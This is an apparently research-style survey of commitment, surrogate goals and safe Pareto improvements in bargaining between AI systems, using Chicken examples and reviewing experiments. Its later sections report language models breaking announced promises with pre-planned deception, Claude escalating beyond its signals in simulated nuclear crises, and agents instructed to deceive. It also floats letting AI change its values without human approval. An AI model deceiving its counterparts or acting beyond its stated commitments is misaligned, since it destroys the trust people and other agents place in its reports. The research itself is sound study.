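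It can be hard to set demands as if one didn't know about the agreement. Oesterheld worries that people who plan to give an AI a surrogate goal in 20 years might let that plan influence many of their earlier decisions, including how they train the AI. It may help if the AI adopts the surrogate goal before deciding what to demand, because it then has something to lose from a clash and so a reason for restraint. Developers who set the demands beforehand, knowing that threats will target something they don't care about, have no such reason.

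Adopting the goal first might also be easier to verify than a promise like Friendly's. DiGiovanni suggests that B might only need to confirm that A's AI has the surrogate goal and fully controls the bargaining. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), covered in a later section, studies SPIs based on commitments that the parties can check only afterwards.

### The justification gap

Even if an SPI is better than the default, an agent may have a third option that it prefers to both. Oesterheld called this a gap in the justification for SPIs, and DiGiovanni restates the problem in the 2026 agenda. In the desert example, Aliceland can be sure that the modified game is at least as good as the original, however Alice and Bob play. But Aliceland could also tell Alice to demand the desert with an army no matter what. If Aliceland expects Bobbesia to back down, this may look better than either game,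 and comparing the two games doesn't rule that out.

The matching programs described earlier solve only part of this problem. If Bobbesia submits one, Aliceland can't gain by submitting anything else. But Aliceland must first expect Bobbesia to submit one, and a program game usually has many other equilibria.

As a solution, Oesterheld suggests that an agent first adopt a surrogate goal and only then consider what other commitments to make. The agent can still decide to be very aggressive, but any resulting clash will do less harm.

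DiGiovanni and colleagues instead look for improvements on every program a player might choose. "Always demand the desert" is then another possible default, which Aliceland can convert into a renegotiation program without lowering its demand. This removes the need to single out one default as what would otherwise happen. But Aliceland must still prefer the converted program to the original when it chooses, which depends on the beliefs discussed above.

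### Commitments that leave no room

A driver who has thrown out the steering wheel can't take part in a lottery that requires both drivers to Swerve one time in three. An early commitment can therefore rule out an SPI even if both drivers would later want one. To avoid this without waiting, a driver could commit at once to "Dare, unless we both have renegotiation programs and they agree on something better than a crash." Unlike the commitment to yield to a firm opponent, this one doesn't give in to demands. If the fallback gives the opponent no more than surrender would, it also gives the opponent little reward for being firm, although both drivers must still avoid becoming bolder because they have a fallback.

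Waiting could be a mistake, because surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. The argument for renegotiation programs assumes that both players choose at the same time, and DiGiovanni notes that the incentives may differ if one moves first. He expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but thinks there is a real chance that the systems or their developers will accidentally rule SPIs out.

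For example, developers worried about misaligned AI might forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, and the system could never adopt one. DiGiovanni suggests letting the system adopt a surrogate goal without approval when it cannot consult a human.

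## Commitments that are hard to observe or verify

Surrogate goals and renegotiation programs, like throwing away the steering wheel in Chicken, help only if the other side learns of them and believes in them. News of a commitment may arrive late or be mistaken, and an observer who sees the commitment clearly may still doubt that it binds. Some promises concern what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose, which nobody can observe.

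### Commitments seen too late

DiGiovanni's two AI systems, each of which could lock in a demand for 60% before verifying the other's lock, had the same trouble as Schelling's bargainers, whose letters crossed in the post. Suppose that an AI without a lock accepts whatever the other's lock leaves, and that two AIs without locks split the resource evenly. If each must decide before it can check on the other, and the other locks in its demand with probability *r*, then:

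- locking in 60% yields 60(1 − *r*)
- waiting yields 40*r* + 50(1 − *r*), or 50 − 10*r*

Locking is better when *r* is below 1/5. In the symmetric equilibrium, each AI locks in its demand 20% of the time, and they clash 4% of the time. The risk of a clash grows quickly with the size of the demand. If both AIs can lock in 90%, each does so 80% of the time, and they clash 64% of the time. In this example, an AI that is going to risk a clash also has no reason to stop at 60%, because any demand above 40% clashes with the other's lock.

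Faster verification helps if the AIs are in no hurry. If each locks in its demand at a random moment during a ten-day period, and verification takes a day, there is a 19% chance that the second AI locks in before it has verified the first one's commitment. If verification takes an hour, the chance is less than 1%. But if the AIs race to commit, both may lock in within the first hour, so even verification that takes an hour would be too slow.

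Strategies that require an agent to adapt before its demand becomes final fail if information about the other side's commitment arrives too late. One example is a commitment to demand 60% "unless I verify that you have made an incompatible commitment". The Boomerang protocol works only if its tentative period is longer than the delay. In the protocol's example, commitments stayed tentative for one minute, so if news of Alice's commitment had taken two minutes to reach Bob, both drivers would have been bound to Dare. Graded refusal can't deter an opponent who chose a demand before learning of the policy, though it still avoids some of the crashes that a firm refusal would cause. Renegotiation programs can work with longer delays because they only have to recognise each other before the clash does any damage.

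### Commitments seen with error

In the running example, suppose that uncommitted drivers Swerve, that 10% of drivers have committed to Dare, and that an observer can tell the two kinds apart with 90% accuracy. Out of 1,000 drivers, 100 are committed, and 90 of them look committed. Of the 900 who aren't, the observer mistakes another 90 for committed drivers. A driver who looks committed therefore has a 1/2 chance of being committed. Daring and Swerving then both have an expected payoff of 2, so the observer is indifferent between them.

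A driver who looks uncommitted is committed only about 1% of the time, so the observer Dares against them. Against drivers who look committed, the observer does equally well on average by Daring or Swerving, and earns an average of 3.6 overall either way. But the observer crashes in 10% of meetings if they Dare against everyone, and in only 1% if they Swerve for drivers who look committed. The observer therefore gains nothing by using the signal, even though it could prevent nine out of ten crashes.

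With these payoffs, an observer should act on a signal of commitment only if its error rate is lower than the share of drivers who are committed. If few drivers are committed, the signal must therefore be very accurate. If only 1% of drivers were committed and the signal was right 95% of the time, the observer would do better to Dare against a driver who seemed to have thrown out the steering wheel.

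Noise has the opposite effect when a crash is much worse. If a crash is worth −100 instead of 0, Daring makes sense only when the other driver is less than about 1% likely to be committed. In the original population, even drivers who look uncommitted are slightly more likely than that to be committed, so the observer Swerves for everyone.

A driver with a yielding commitment crashes if they miss a real commitment by their opponent, and gives way unnecessarily if they see one that isn't there, so opponents can gain by looking committed. Programs that Swerve only for an identical program are also vulnerable to such errors. If each misreads the other 10% of the time, one exploits the other in 18% of meetings, and they crash in 1%.

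Graded refusal holds up better when B sometimes misreads A's move. With perfect observation, B deterred A by answering slightly more than a quarter of Dares with a Dare. B must answer about 29% of apparent Dares this way if B reads A's move with 90% accuracy, and about 40% if accuracy falls to 75%. But B will then sometimes Dare against a driver who Swerved. That driver gets 1 instead of 3, while B gets 4, so the driver may suspect that B misread the move on purpose.

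### Does moving first still help?

In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight noise can remove the advantage of moving first. Turocy (2016) works through Bagwell's example in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. A leader and a follower each choose between two moves, S and C. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
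|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and follower move at the same time, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does. The follower then also plays C, and each gets 4. But if the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, the leader can play S and get 5, because the follower will also play S.

Now suppose the follower sees the wrong move 1% of the time. If the follower were sure the leader would play S, it would dismiss any sighting of C as an error and play S regardless. The leader could then switch to C and get 6, so the leader can't be certain to play S in equilibrium. The only equilibrium without randomising is the one where both play C, as if the follower saw nothing.

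Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed equilibria, one of which always stays close to the original outcome when the noise is small. With 1% noise, the leader plays S 99% of the time. A follower who sees S plays S. A follower who sees C can't tell whether the signal is wrong or the leader has actually played C, and plays S 49% of the time. The leader expects about 4.99, almost the full advantage. Turocy's calculations show that an equilibrium of this kind survives until the signal's accuracy falls to 75%.

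The leader has to play C occasionally for the signal to be informative. Van Damme and Hurkens also use a theory of how players choose among several equilibria to argue that rational players would settle on this one. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) study games with more than two players. They find that for almost all payoffs, at least one of the outcomes that sequential reasoning predicts without noise changes only slightly when a small amount of noise is added.

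Chicken differs from Bagwell's example because A Daring and B Swerving is already an equilibrium when the drivers move simultaneously. Noisy observation preserves this equilibrium but lets B resist A's commitment. Suppose B is certain that A will Swerve. If B sees A throw out the steering wheel, B concludes that the observation is wrong and Dares. If A foresees this, A Swerves, so B's belief is correct. With perfect observation, B would know that ignoring the missing wheel and Daring would cause a crash.

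This follows from the rule about error rates. If B is certain beforehand that A won't commit, any error rate is too high for B to give way to the signal. But B should ignore the signal only if it is nearly certain of this. When the signal is wrong one time in a thousand, B should give way even if it had thought there was only a 1% chance that A would commit.

Observing the leader may also be costly for the follower. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small cost of observing makes payoffs the same as if the follower could see nothing. A follower who is sure what the leader has done has no reason to bear the cost of checking, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to keep to the commitment. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value when players are less than fully rational and sometimes make mistakes, because the follower then has a reason to check.

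### Claims of uncertain size

Graded refusal also requires an agent to know how much the other side is demanding. This may be unclear in real disputes, for example when one country builds an installation on a contested island and others can't tell whether it is for civilian or military use. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, models a claimant who takes a share *x* of a surplus worth 1. A responder sees a noisy signal of *x* and either accepts the claim or fights, which leaves both with 0. The claimant can take more than the whole surplus, in which case accepting is worse for the responder than fighting.

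In any equilibrium where the responder sometimes accepts, the claimant takes exactly the whole surplus. The responder is then indifferent between accepting and fighting, and must sometimes fight, because if the responder always accepted, the claimant would take even more.

Both would be better off if the claimant took a penny less and the responder knew it. But the claimant can't prove they took less, and saying so doesn't help because someone who had taken more would say the same. Without proof, the claimant has no reason to take a penny less, because the small reduction in the risk of conflict is worth less than a penny to them.

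In the equilibrium with the least conflict, the responder fights whenever the signal exceeds some cutoff. The claimant chooses *x* to maximize *x* times the chance that the signal stays below the cutoff, so the cutoff must make *x* = 1 the best choice. For errors that follow a bell curve, this condition gives the following risks:

| Standard deviation of the error, as a share of the surplus | Chance of conflict |
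|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 30% |

These conflicts happen although each side knows exactly what the other wants and how much it would lose by fighting.

If the two sides meet repeatedly and both can see the signal, the responder can leave the claimant a modest share and fight whenever the signal crosses a known line. If the responder doesn't fight after a crossing, both sides know that deterrence has failed and may slide into permanent conflict, which gives the responder a reason to enforce the line. When only the responder sees the signal, this reason disappears because the claimant can't tell that a crossing went unpunished. Wolitzky shows that under a large class of strategies, the responder then can't stop the claimant from taking everything, though patient players can still make conflict rare. A threat to punish excessive claims may therefore work better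 with shared inspections than with private intelligence.

### Refusing to look

Wolitzky also studies players who take turns making claims. In the equilibria the paper focuses on, a player does better when the other side sees its claims more precisely and when it sees the other side's claims less precisely. A firm might therefore benefit from skilled lawyers who write clear contracts and a chief executive who is too busy to read the other side's replies.

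Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, isolate the second advantage. A and B each demand part of 100 points, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. A goes first, but B decides beforehand whether to look at A's demand. If A knows that B will look, A demands 99 or 100, because B can then do no better than take what is left. If A knows that B won't look, A can't rely on B to adapt, and Poulsen and Roos assume that both demand 50, the obvious division.

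B's refusal to look works only if A knows about it. If B decides in secret, refusing can't change what A demands, so B might as well look. A expects this and demands almost everything.

If both sides try to have their own commitments seen without seeing the other's, neither gains an advantage. Suppose a driver who refuses to look can commit to Dare in front of one who looks, which gives the first driver a payoff of 4 and the second a payoff of 1. If both drivers look, they settle the matter with a coin toss. If both refuse, they can't see each other's commitments, so they play the mixed equilibrium of the ordinary game.

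| | B looks | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A looks** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 4 |
| **A refuses** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each driver does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse, and they crash in a quarter of meetings. DiGiovanni described the same return to simultaneous Chicken when two updateless agents ignore each other's demands. The players in Poulsen and Roos's game can fall back on an even split, but the drivers have no equally obvious way to decide who yields.

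However, the table is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a conditional commitment such as "I will look if you look" could help. Each driver would have to verify that the other was looking and had not already committed. Agreeing to look may be easier than agreeing on who should Dare, because both drivers prefer looking together to refusing together.

### Commitments that may not bind

Suppose B sees A throw out a steering wheel but suspects that it was a spare. If A can still steer, A will swerve at the last moment if B doesn't. Swerving earns B 1 either way. Daring earns B 4 if A is bluffing and 0 if not, so B should Swerve only if at least 75% sure that A is bound. One bluff for every three real commitments is enough to lower B's confidence to that level. Commitments that fail at random have less of this problem, because trusting observers encourage bluffing but don't make random failures more common.

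Yielding strategies are especially easy to exploit, since a driver who yields to every apparent commitment rewards others for faking them. Program games also depend on commitments being real, because an agent might show one program and run another. This would defeat both matching programs and renegotiation programs.

Leskelä's *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys four ways advanced AI systems might make their commitments believable. A good method should work for many kinds of commitment, suit the systems people actually build, and not use more resources than the agreements are worth. None of the four clearly meets all three requirements.

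The most direct way to make commitments verifiable is to build AI systems that can read each other. Early work on AI safety often imagined systems with compact designs and explicit goals, which another system could inspect. Leskelä considers this less plausible for systems produced by large-scale training, whose inner workings may be as opaque as a human brain. AI systems trained in different ways might understand each other less well than people do, since people share an evolutionary history. Advanced systems could later redesign themselves to be readable, but an inspector would also have to rule out that a system had secretly arranged something in the outside world beforehand.

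AI systems that can't read each other could jointly build a more capable *arbitrator* to judge whether their commitments are sincere. They might accept it more easily because it wouldn't have to punish anyone. Leskelä doubts that a large advantage in computing power would be enough, since people still can't fully explain the behavior of a roundworm with 302 neurons. The arbitrator might have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a system's history and small inconsistencies in its behavior, and it would have to keep growing as the other systems did. This could take more resources than the systems gained from being able to trust each other.

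A *network of trust* could require fewer resources. If A and B share many components, and B and C have a long history together, A and C could make agreements through B. This method extends existing trust, so it doesn't help two rivals with no reliable intermediary. It also gives B some power over A and C.

The last approach moves the commitment from the agent's complicated mind to a simple automatic device, which outsiders can understand more easily. Leskelä's example is a Soviet nuclear control system that sensor readings alone could presumably trigger. But the device's simplicity is a drawback for careful commitment. "Retaliate if the sensors detect an attack" is easy to automate, whereas "demand 60% unless the other side has a renegotiation program that proposes something better" requires judgment. A simple device may therefore make threats credible sooner than it makes their exceptions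 credible. If its sensors are unreliable, it also acts automatically on mistaken observations.

### Revealing only what is safe to reveal

An agent may be able to prove something that would prevent a clash but be afraid to, because the proof would also reveal information that could be used against it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give an example in which one country offers another a division of disputed territory without knowing how strong the other's army is. The second country could invite inspectors to verify its strength, but they would also discover its weak point, which the first country could then attack.

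Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 if they fight, whoever wins. The second country would win 70% of the time if strong and 30% if weak, so a strong country expects 0.6 from war and a weak one 0.2. If the first country thinks the second is 10% likely to be strong, its best offer is 0.2, which a weak country accepts and a strong one rejects in favor of war. A strong country has no reason to allow inspections. They would expose its weak point, and the best offer it could expect afterwards is 0.6, the same as it expects from war.

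The countries can avoid this war if each can make disclosure depend on the other's commitments. The second country might admit inspectors only if the first has committed to offer 0.7 to a strong opponent and not to attack the weak point. The second country then gets 0.7 instead of the 0.6 it would get from war, and the first gets 0.3 instead of 0.2.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general version of this result, extending the commitment folk theorem to games with private information. Their devices reveal information only to players who have submitted the expected device, because a punishment may work only if its target remains uninformed. With these devices, players can sustain any efficient outcome that gives each of them, given their private information, at least what they could secure if the others punished them. As in the original theorem, they still have to agree on which outcome to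 aim for.

They also do this with programs that simulate each other, like those described earlier, and that cooperate and disclose unconditionally with a small probability. This leaves a little room for exploitation. If the probability is 1%, a player can gain at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff by deviating.

The method needs a way to show that an agent runs the program it has shared. Sharing the program may also reveal the secrets it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping an agent's strategy code separate from its private information, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box. The copies would report only what their programs allowed, and the box would delete its contents if one tried to send out anything else. The agents would still have to trust the box. Agents trained by different developers might also be unable to understand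 each other's commitments, even with full access.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Agents can avoid some of these problems by making promises about visible behavior. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* calls a commitment *ex post verifiable* if observers can detect a breach by watching how the game is played. Courts or reputational damage could then enforce the promise without anyone needing to know what the agents think. In the story of Aliceland and Bobbesia, by contrast, each country had to be confident that the other's representative really treated a stand-off as a war.

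The paper's main example is a dispute over a sea passage opened by melting ice. Each of two countries can claim the disputed part by sending a navy or by making an announcement. If both announce, they get 2 each. If only one sends a navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send navies, they fight and get −10 each.

The countries could also let one of them control the whole passage, including the other's established waters. This produces a larger total, 8 for the controller and −1 for the other, but neither would normally allow it. They can use this larger total by agreeing to a token game in which each writes down "navy" or "announcement". They then act on the result as follows:

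- If one wrote "navy" and the other "announcement", the first has a 2/3 chance of controlling the whole passage and the second has a 1/3 chance. Their expected payoffs are 5 and 2.
- If both wrote "announcement", each has a 40% chance of controlling the whole passage. Otherwise they share the disputed part. Each expects 3.2.
- If both wrote "navy", they fight half the time and otherwise share the disputed part. Each expects −4.

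Every original payoff *v* has become 0.6*v* + 2, which is at least as high. (The paper's table has −5.5 for the last case, but its formula gives −4.) Because the payoffs keep the same proportions, the countries have no reason to change their choices. Outsiders can check that the lottery was fair and that each country obeyed it without knowing why either country wrote "navy".

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* studies two other kinds of promise. In *disarmament*, players give up certain actions. This is easy to observe, but it may change how they play. If Aliceland and Bobbesia had only banned armies, Alice and Bob would have had less reason not to demand the desert. In *default remapping*, players reveal what they would otherwise have done and promise to do something else based on it. For example, two countries that would have fought a war might hold a lottery instead.

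The paper also covers how hard it is for a computer to find such improvements. A problem solvable in "polynomial time" stays fairly manageable as the number of possible outcomes grows. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that solves every case of an "NP-hard" problem, a category that includes "NP-complete" problems.

| Type of promise | Difficulty of deciding whether an improvement exists |
|---|---|
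| Disarmament | NP-complete |
| Token game whose results can be lotteries | Polynomial time |
| Token game whose results are single outcomes | Polynomial time for a fixed number of players |
| Default remapping by one player | NP-hard |
| Default remapping by all players | Polynomial time |

Even checking whether a particular disarmament proposal is an SPI is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, a problem thought to be of intermediate difficulty. These results describe the worst cases, though, and two drivers with two moves each could check every possibility.

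The drivers face the problem described earlier, that no token game produces an SPI on Chicken. In a two-player game, a token game with lotteries can always produce an SPI if every outcome the players might otherwise reach is inefficient, as in the dispute over the sea passage. It can never do so if two or more of those outcomes are efficient and have different payoffs. Default remapping by all players would work in Chicken because it can replace the crash and leave the other outcomes unchanged.

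But each driver would then have to prove what they would otherwise have done. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* accepts that this is a strong assumption, although it may hold for a player known to be copying a public figure or following a forthcoming recommendation. If drivers could announce their defaults without proof, they could announce Dare without fearing a crash, and the milder clash would again lead them to demand more.

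### What an agent would have demanded

Friendly promises Clippy that it will demand no more if Clippy joins the procedure than if Clippy stays out. This promise raises the same problem, because Clippy sees only one of the two demands. If Friendly had promised to Swerve and then Dared, everyone could see the breach. If it broke this promise, a court would have no second demand to compare with the first, and Friendly's reputation wouldn't suffer.

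Clippy could try to examine how Friendly chose its demand. If a short program chose the demand and Clippy's decision was one of its inputs, Clippy could rerun the program with that input changed. A longer, less orderly decision process would be much harder to repeat. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that Clippy would have to establish what Friendly would have done with beliefs it never held.

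Friendly might have lowered its demand after a refusal because it took the refusal as a sign that Clippy was ready to fight. In that case, a difference between the two demands wouldn't prove that the procedure itself had made Friendly bolder. Before checking the promise, they would have to agree on which information Friendly was allowed to use.

Friendly could solve part of the problem by publishing a salted hash of its demand before Clippy decides whether to join, and revealing the demand afterwards. Clippy could then check that its decision hadn't affected the demand. This might be enough for participation independence, but not for foreknowledge independence, because the hash doesn't show whether Friendly expected Clippy to join and asked for more as a result. Friendly could avoid this suspicion by publishing the hash before anyone had thought of the procedure, but it would have had no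 obvious reason to do so then.

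## Experiments with people and AI systems

Theories differ on how aggressively bargainers will commit, partly because they assume different responses from the other side. Laboratory experiments with people can test some of these assumptions. Researchers have also begun to observe AI systems in similar games, although few of those systems could bind themselves.

### Dividing 12 euros

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) asked pairs of students in Germany to divide 12 euros. The proposer offered the responder a whole number of euros, and the responder accepted or refused. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

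The experiment had 288 participants, 96 in each of three treatments. Each kept the same role for 16 rounds and never met the same partner twice.

- **No commitment:** The responder chose the smallest offer they would accept, but the proposer didn't see this minimum before making an offer.
- **Responder only:** The proposer saw the responder's minimum first, and the responder could not go below it.
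- **Both:** Each player chose a binding minimum for themselves without seeing the other's. Both minimums then appeared on their screens, and the proposer made an offer. If the minimums added up to more than 12, no deal was possible.

Suppose the players care only about their own money. With no commitment, the responder should accept any offer, so the proposer keeps all 12 euros. If only the responder can commit, the responder should insist on 10. The proposer then gets 2, the same as in an impasse, and the theory assumes that an indifferent player agrees.

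When both players can commit, many pairs of minimums that add up to 12 are equilibria, but the proposer gains nothing by committing. If the proposer commits to 6 and the responder to 7, the proposer ends up with 2, whereas a flexible proposer could have offered 7 and kept 5. Chlaß and Miettinen therefore predicted that proposers would stay flexible and that responders would again insist on 10.

No responder committed to 10 in either treatment. Their commitments clustered around 6, the even split. When both sides could commit, proposers committed too, and by the last rounds almost everyone in both roles had chosen 5 or 6. Nearly all pairs then reached a deal, whether one side or both could commit. Without commitments, responders kept refusing low offers, and the chance of agreement in the last round was 21 to 26 percentage points lower, according to the regression estimates.

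Responders gained from this, earning an estimated 6 euros in the last round instead of 3.6. Proposers earned about as much as they did without commitments, because they made smaller claims but lost fewer deals. The responders' visible minimums were more than 2 euros higher than the hidden ones, but fewer deals failed because proposers could see the minimums in time instead of having to guess them.

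The players needed practice to coordinate this well. When both could commit, agreement became about two percentage points more likely with each round, as commitments to 7 or more grew rarer. Two agents in a single high-stakes encounter would have no such practice.

The players also had to settle on one idea of fairness. An equal split of the money gives each player 6 euros, but an equal split of the *gains* from agreeing gives the proposer 7 and the responder 5, because the proposer starts with 2. If proposers had insisted on 7 and responders on 6, their demands would have exceeded the total by one euro and they would have lost the deal. Most players chose the simpler standard, an equal split of the money. Students at the same university might agree on a standard more easily than countries or AI systems from different developers would.

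### Why people asked for so little

One of the four explanations Chlaß and Miettinen consider is a dislike of unequal outcomes. This would explain the even splits, but not why responders who could commit were more moderate than proposers in the treatment without commitments. Both groups had the same opportunity to take nearly everything, yet seven of the proposers tried to keep 10 euros or more at least once.

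Another possibility is that people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more. This fits the results of the treatment in which only responders could commit. But when both could commit, proposers who expected responders to make mistakes would have had even more reason to stay flexible, so they should have made lower commitments than responders. In the last round, however, the two groups' commitments were indistinguishable.

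Chlaß and Miettinen favor the remaining explanations, reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity. A responder who commits to 6 leaves the proposer the chance of an equal share, and the proposer may return the kindness, while a responder who commits to 9 removes that chance and may provoke the proposer to refuse out of spite. People who care about equal opportunity also object to one side having much more freedom to choose, and expect that side to compensate the other. Players who often argued from equal rights on a test of moral reasoning tended to behave as the equal-opportunity explanation predicts. But both explanations predict much the same behavior in these games, so it is hard to tell them apart from the bargaining results.

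If either is right, we learn less from the experiment about purely self-interested agents than about a population with some resistance to bullying. Kokotajlo hoped that such defences would make aggressive commitments unprofitable, and they seem to have done so here. The players also showed some of the fear that Schelling expected. Responders committed to about a third of a euro less when proposers could also commit, although the theory predicted no difference.

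The design leaves out most of what makes commitment risky in other settings. Commitments were free, never failed, and always reached the other player before the offer. Nobody could bluff, commit earlier than the other player, or make an exception for a firm opponent. The players could still choose incompatible minimums, but an impasse cost them only 10 euros in total.

### Choosing the cost of backing down

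Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, let responders decide how firmly to commit. Each responder announced a minimum acceptable offer and chose a penalty for accepting less. If the minimum is 6 euros and the penalty is 2, the responder still gains by accepting any offer above 2, so the proposer can safely ignore the minimum. If the penalty is 6, the responder would lose money by accepting less than 6.

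Fewer than 40% of responders chose a penalty high enough to make their commitment fully credible, even though proposers offered more to those who did. The rest gave up better offers, and some may not have realised how much a higher penalty would help them. So although a weak penalty leaves a way out, choosing one may not have been a sign of careful commitment.

Proposers could commit too, and in some versions of the experiment, responders learned of the proposer's commitment before choosing their own. Chlaß and Miettinen report that this information made no difference to how responders committed. This is discouraging for strategies that yield to a committed opponent, because they work only if people notice the commitment and adapt to it. A rational agent would have used the information, however, so the result may reflect limits of human attention more than a flaw in the strategies.

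### Language models playing Chicken

Several recent studies have tested language models in Chicken-like games. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 379 scenarios with the structure of Chicken, based on a catalogue of risks from AI. Each model chose for both sides, seeing the scenario from one side at a time. Both sides gave way in 77% of cases. The rate ranged from 92% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 36% for Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

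When the same models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides cooperated in only 47% of scenarios. Cobben and colleagues think the disastrous result of a crash restrained the models in Chicken. Most models also became more self-interested in both games when the prompt listed numerical payoffs.

The researchers then tried to improve the results by adding a message or a contract to the prompts of six models. In Chicken, models often went straight when told that the other party would swerve, and crashes rose from 6% of cases to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts.

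A driver who is sure that the other will Swerve does better by Daring, so if both drivers receive the same assurance and act on it, they crash. The contract was only text in a prompt, so either driver could still Dare. Such an assurance would be safer if it were conditional ("I will Swerve only if you do") and enforced.

Across all six types of game in the study, a trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points, compared with 3 for contracts. A mediator can tell one driver to go and the other to give way, much as a coin toss would.

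These results show how models respond to a description of a commitment, but not how they would behave if they could make one. Models also coordinate more easily when they play against copies of themselves. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the share of best outcomes fell by an average of 6 percentage points across the games. Stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested.

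### Announcements that may not bind

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, studied whether language models do what they announce. In each round, a model made a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then acted. The researchers tested three leading models in six ten-round games.

When a model broke an announcement, its private plan usually already included the break. This was true of over 90% of broken announcements in the conditions with the most deception. The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break almost all of them in another, so a good record in one kind of negotiation may be a poor guide to how a model will behave in a different kind.

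Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk, or non-binding statements. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted all ten rounds. In Chicken, a model that treats announcements as binding would Swerve for any opponent who announced a Dare, and the opponent would get a payoff of 4 without committing to anything. If both models treat announcements as cheap talk, announcing a Dare has no effect.

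*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested models in six games played only once, and found that they readily broke public promises when doing so benefited them. The researchers wrote the promises themselves, to separate a model's tendency to break its word from its skill at choosing what to say. They expect that models would also break promises the models had written. That seems plausible, but a model might be more likely to break a promise that someone else made on its behalf.

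Models may also do *more* than they have announced. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models discussed commitment explicitly in 62% to 85% of their games. The researchers compared the actions that Claude signalled with those it took:

| Level of escalation | Did what it signalled | Did less | Did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
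| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

A rival who judged Claude by its early record would have believed its signals and then underestimated how far it would go. The surprise may give Claude an advantage, but its willingness to go further can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it, just as the secret doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* failed to deter an attack.

### Reading each other's programs

Program games avoid the problem of empty announcements, provided that players can understand the programs they read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to read 239 programs written for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time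 when they scrambled nearly every other name as well.

This accuracy might not be enough in Chicken. Under the earlier rule about error rates, a model that misread one program in eight should ignore its reading unless more than one in eight of its opponents were firm. The models also did worse on programs that make random choices, as graded refusal does.

The test is also easier than a driver's task. It covers only how a program treats an opponent who always cooperates, but a driver also needs to know how the program responds to Dare. Against a cooperator, a program that always Swerves looks the same as one that answers Dare with Dare.

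Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read each other's code. The agents played ten rounds, and after each one they saw their opponent's last program and could rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped.

The programs analysed each other's code most in the first round. After that, the agents relied more on what had happened in earlier rounds and adapted by rewriting their own programs. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents.

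The researchers also simulated populations in which the more successful types of agent became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the non-deceptive or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a second game, where agents collected colored coins on a grid, the simple payoff maximizers took over. Agents that could read each other's programs could therefore reach more than one outcome, as the commitment folk theorem would lead us to expect. Neither game was Chicken, where punishing an aggressive program hurts the punisher too.

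### Agents that learn to make agreements

The agents in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* could bind themselves only by all accepting a combined plan. They learned what to propose and accept by trial and error, each trying to maximize its own reward. When an agent adjusted its proposals, it accounted for how they would affect how likely the others were to accept.

The researchers compared these agents with three alternatives: agents that learned independently, agents that could agree to pay each other, and agents with a mediator trained to maximize the total reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents with joint commitments learned to cooperate, while the independent agents and those that could make payments settled on joint defection. The mediator came second, but only when it didn't have to give the agents a reason to obey it.

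Another game comes closer to a bargaining problem. If one agent gives way and the other doesn't, the first loses 1 and the second gains 2. Otherwise both get 0. No single-step plan can benefit both agents, so the researchers let them commit to several steps at once. The agents learned to take turns giving way, and each earned an average of 0.5 per step. Similarly, two drivers who meet every day could take turns, one Daring while the other Swerves, and average 2.5 each.

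The method also worked in larger groups. In a game where up to ten agents decided whether to contribute to a shared fund, they agreed on a joint plan more than 99% of the time.

In these games, however, no agent can bind itself alone, so incompatible commitments can never arise. The experiments show that self-interested agents can learn to use a safe commitment device, but not that they would choose it if they could instead bind themselves alone before the other agent did. The agents also trained together using the same method, unlike rivals who meet for the first time.

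If the other agent keeps proposing defection, the agents fall back on rejecting its plan and defecting too. This is sensible in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken an agent that answered a committed Dare by Daring too would crash. The agents' choice after a failed agreement also doesn't depend on what the other agent proposed, so they couldn't use a proposal to Dare as a warning.

### Testing for commitments that rule out better deals

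A language model might also harm its user by recommending a commitment that rules out any later SPI. For example, it might instruct a company's bargaining agent to "demand 60%, and never reconsider."

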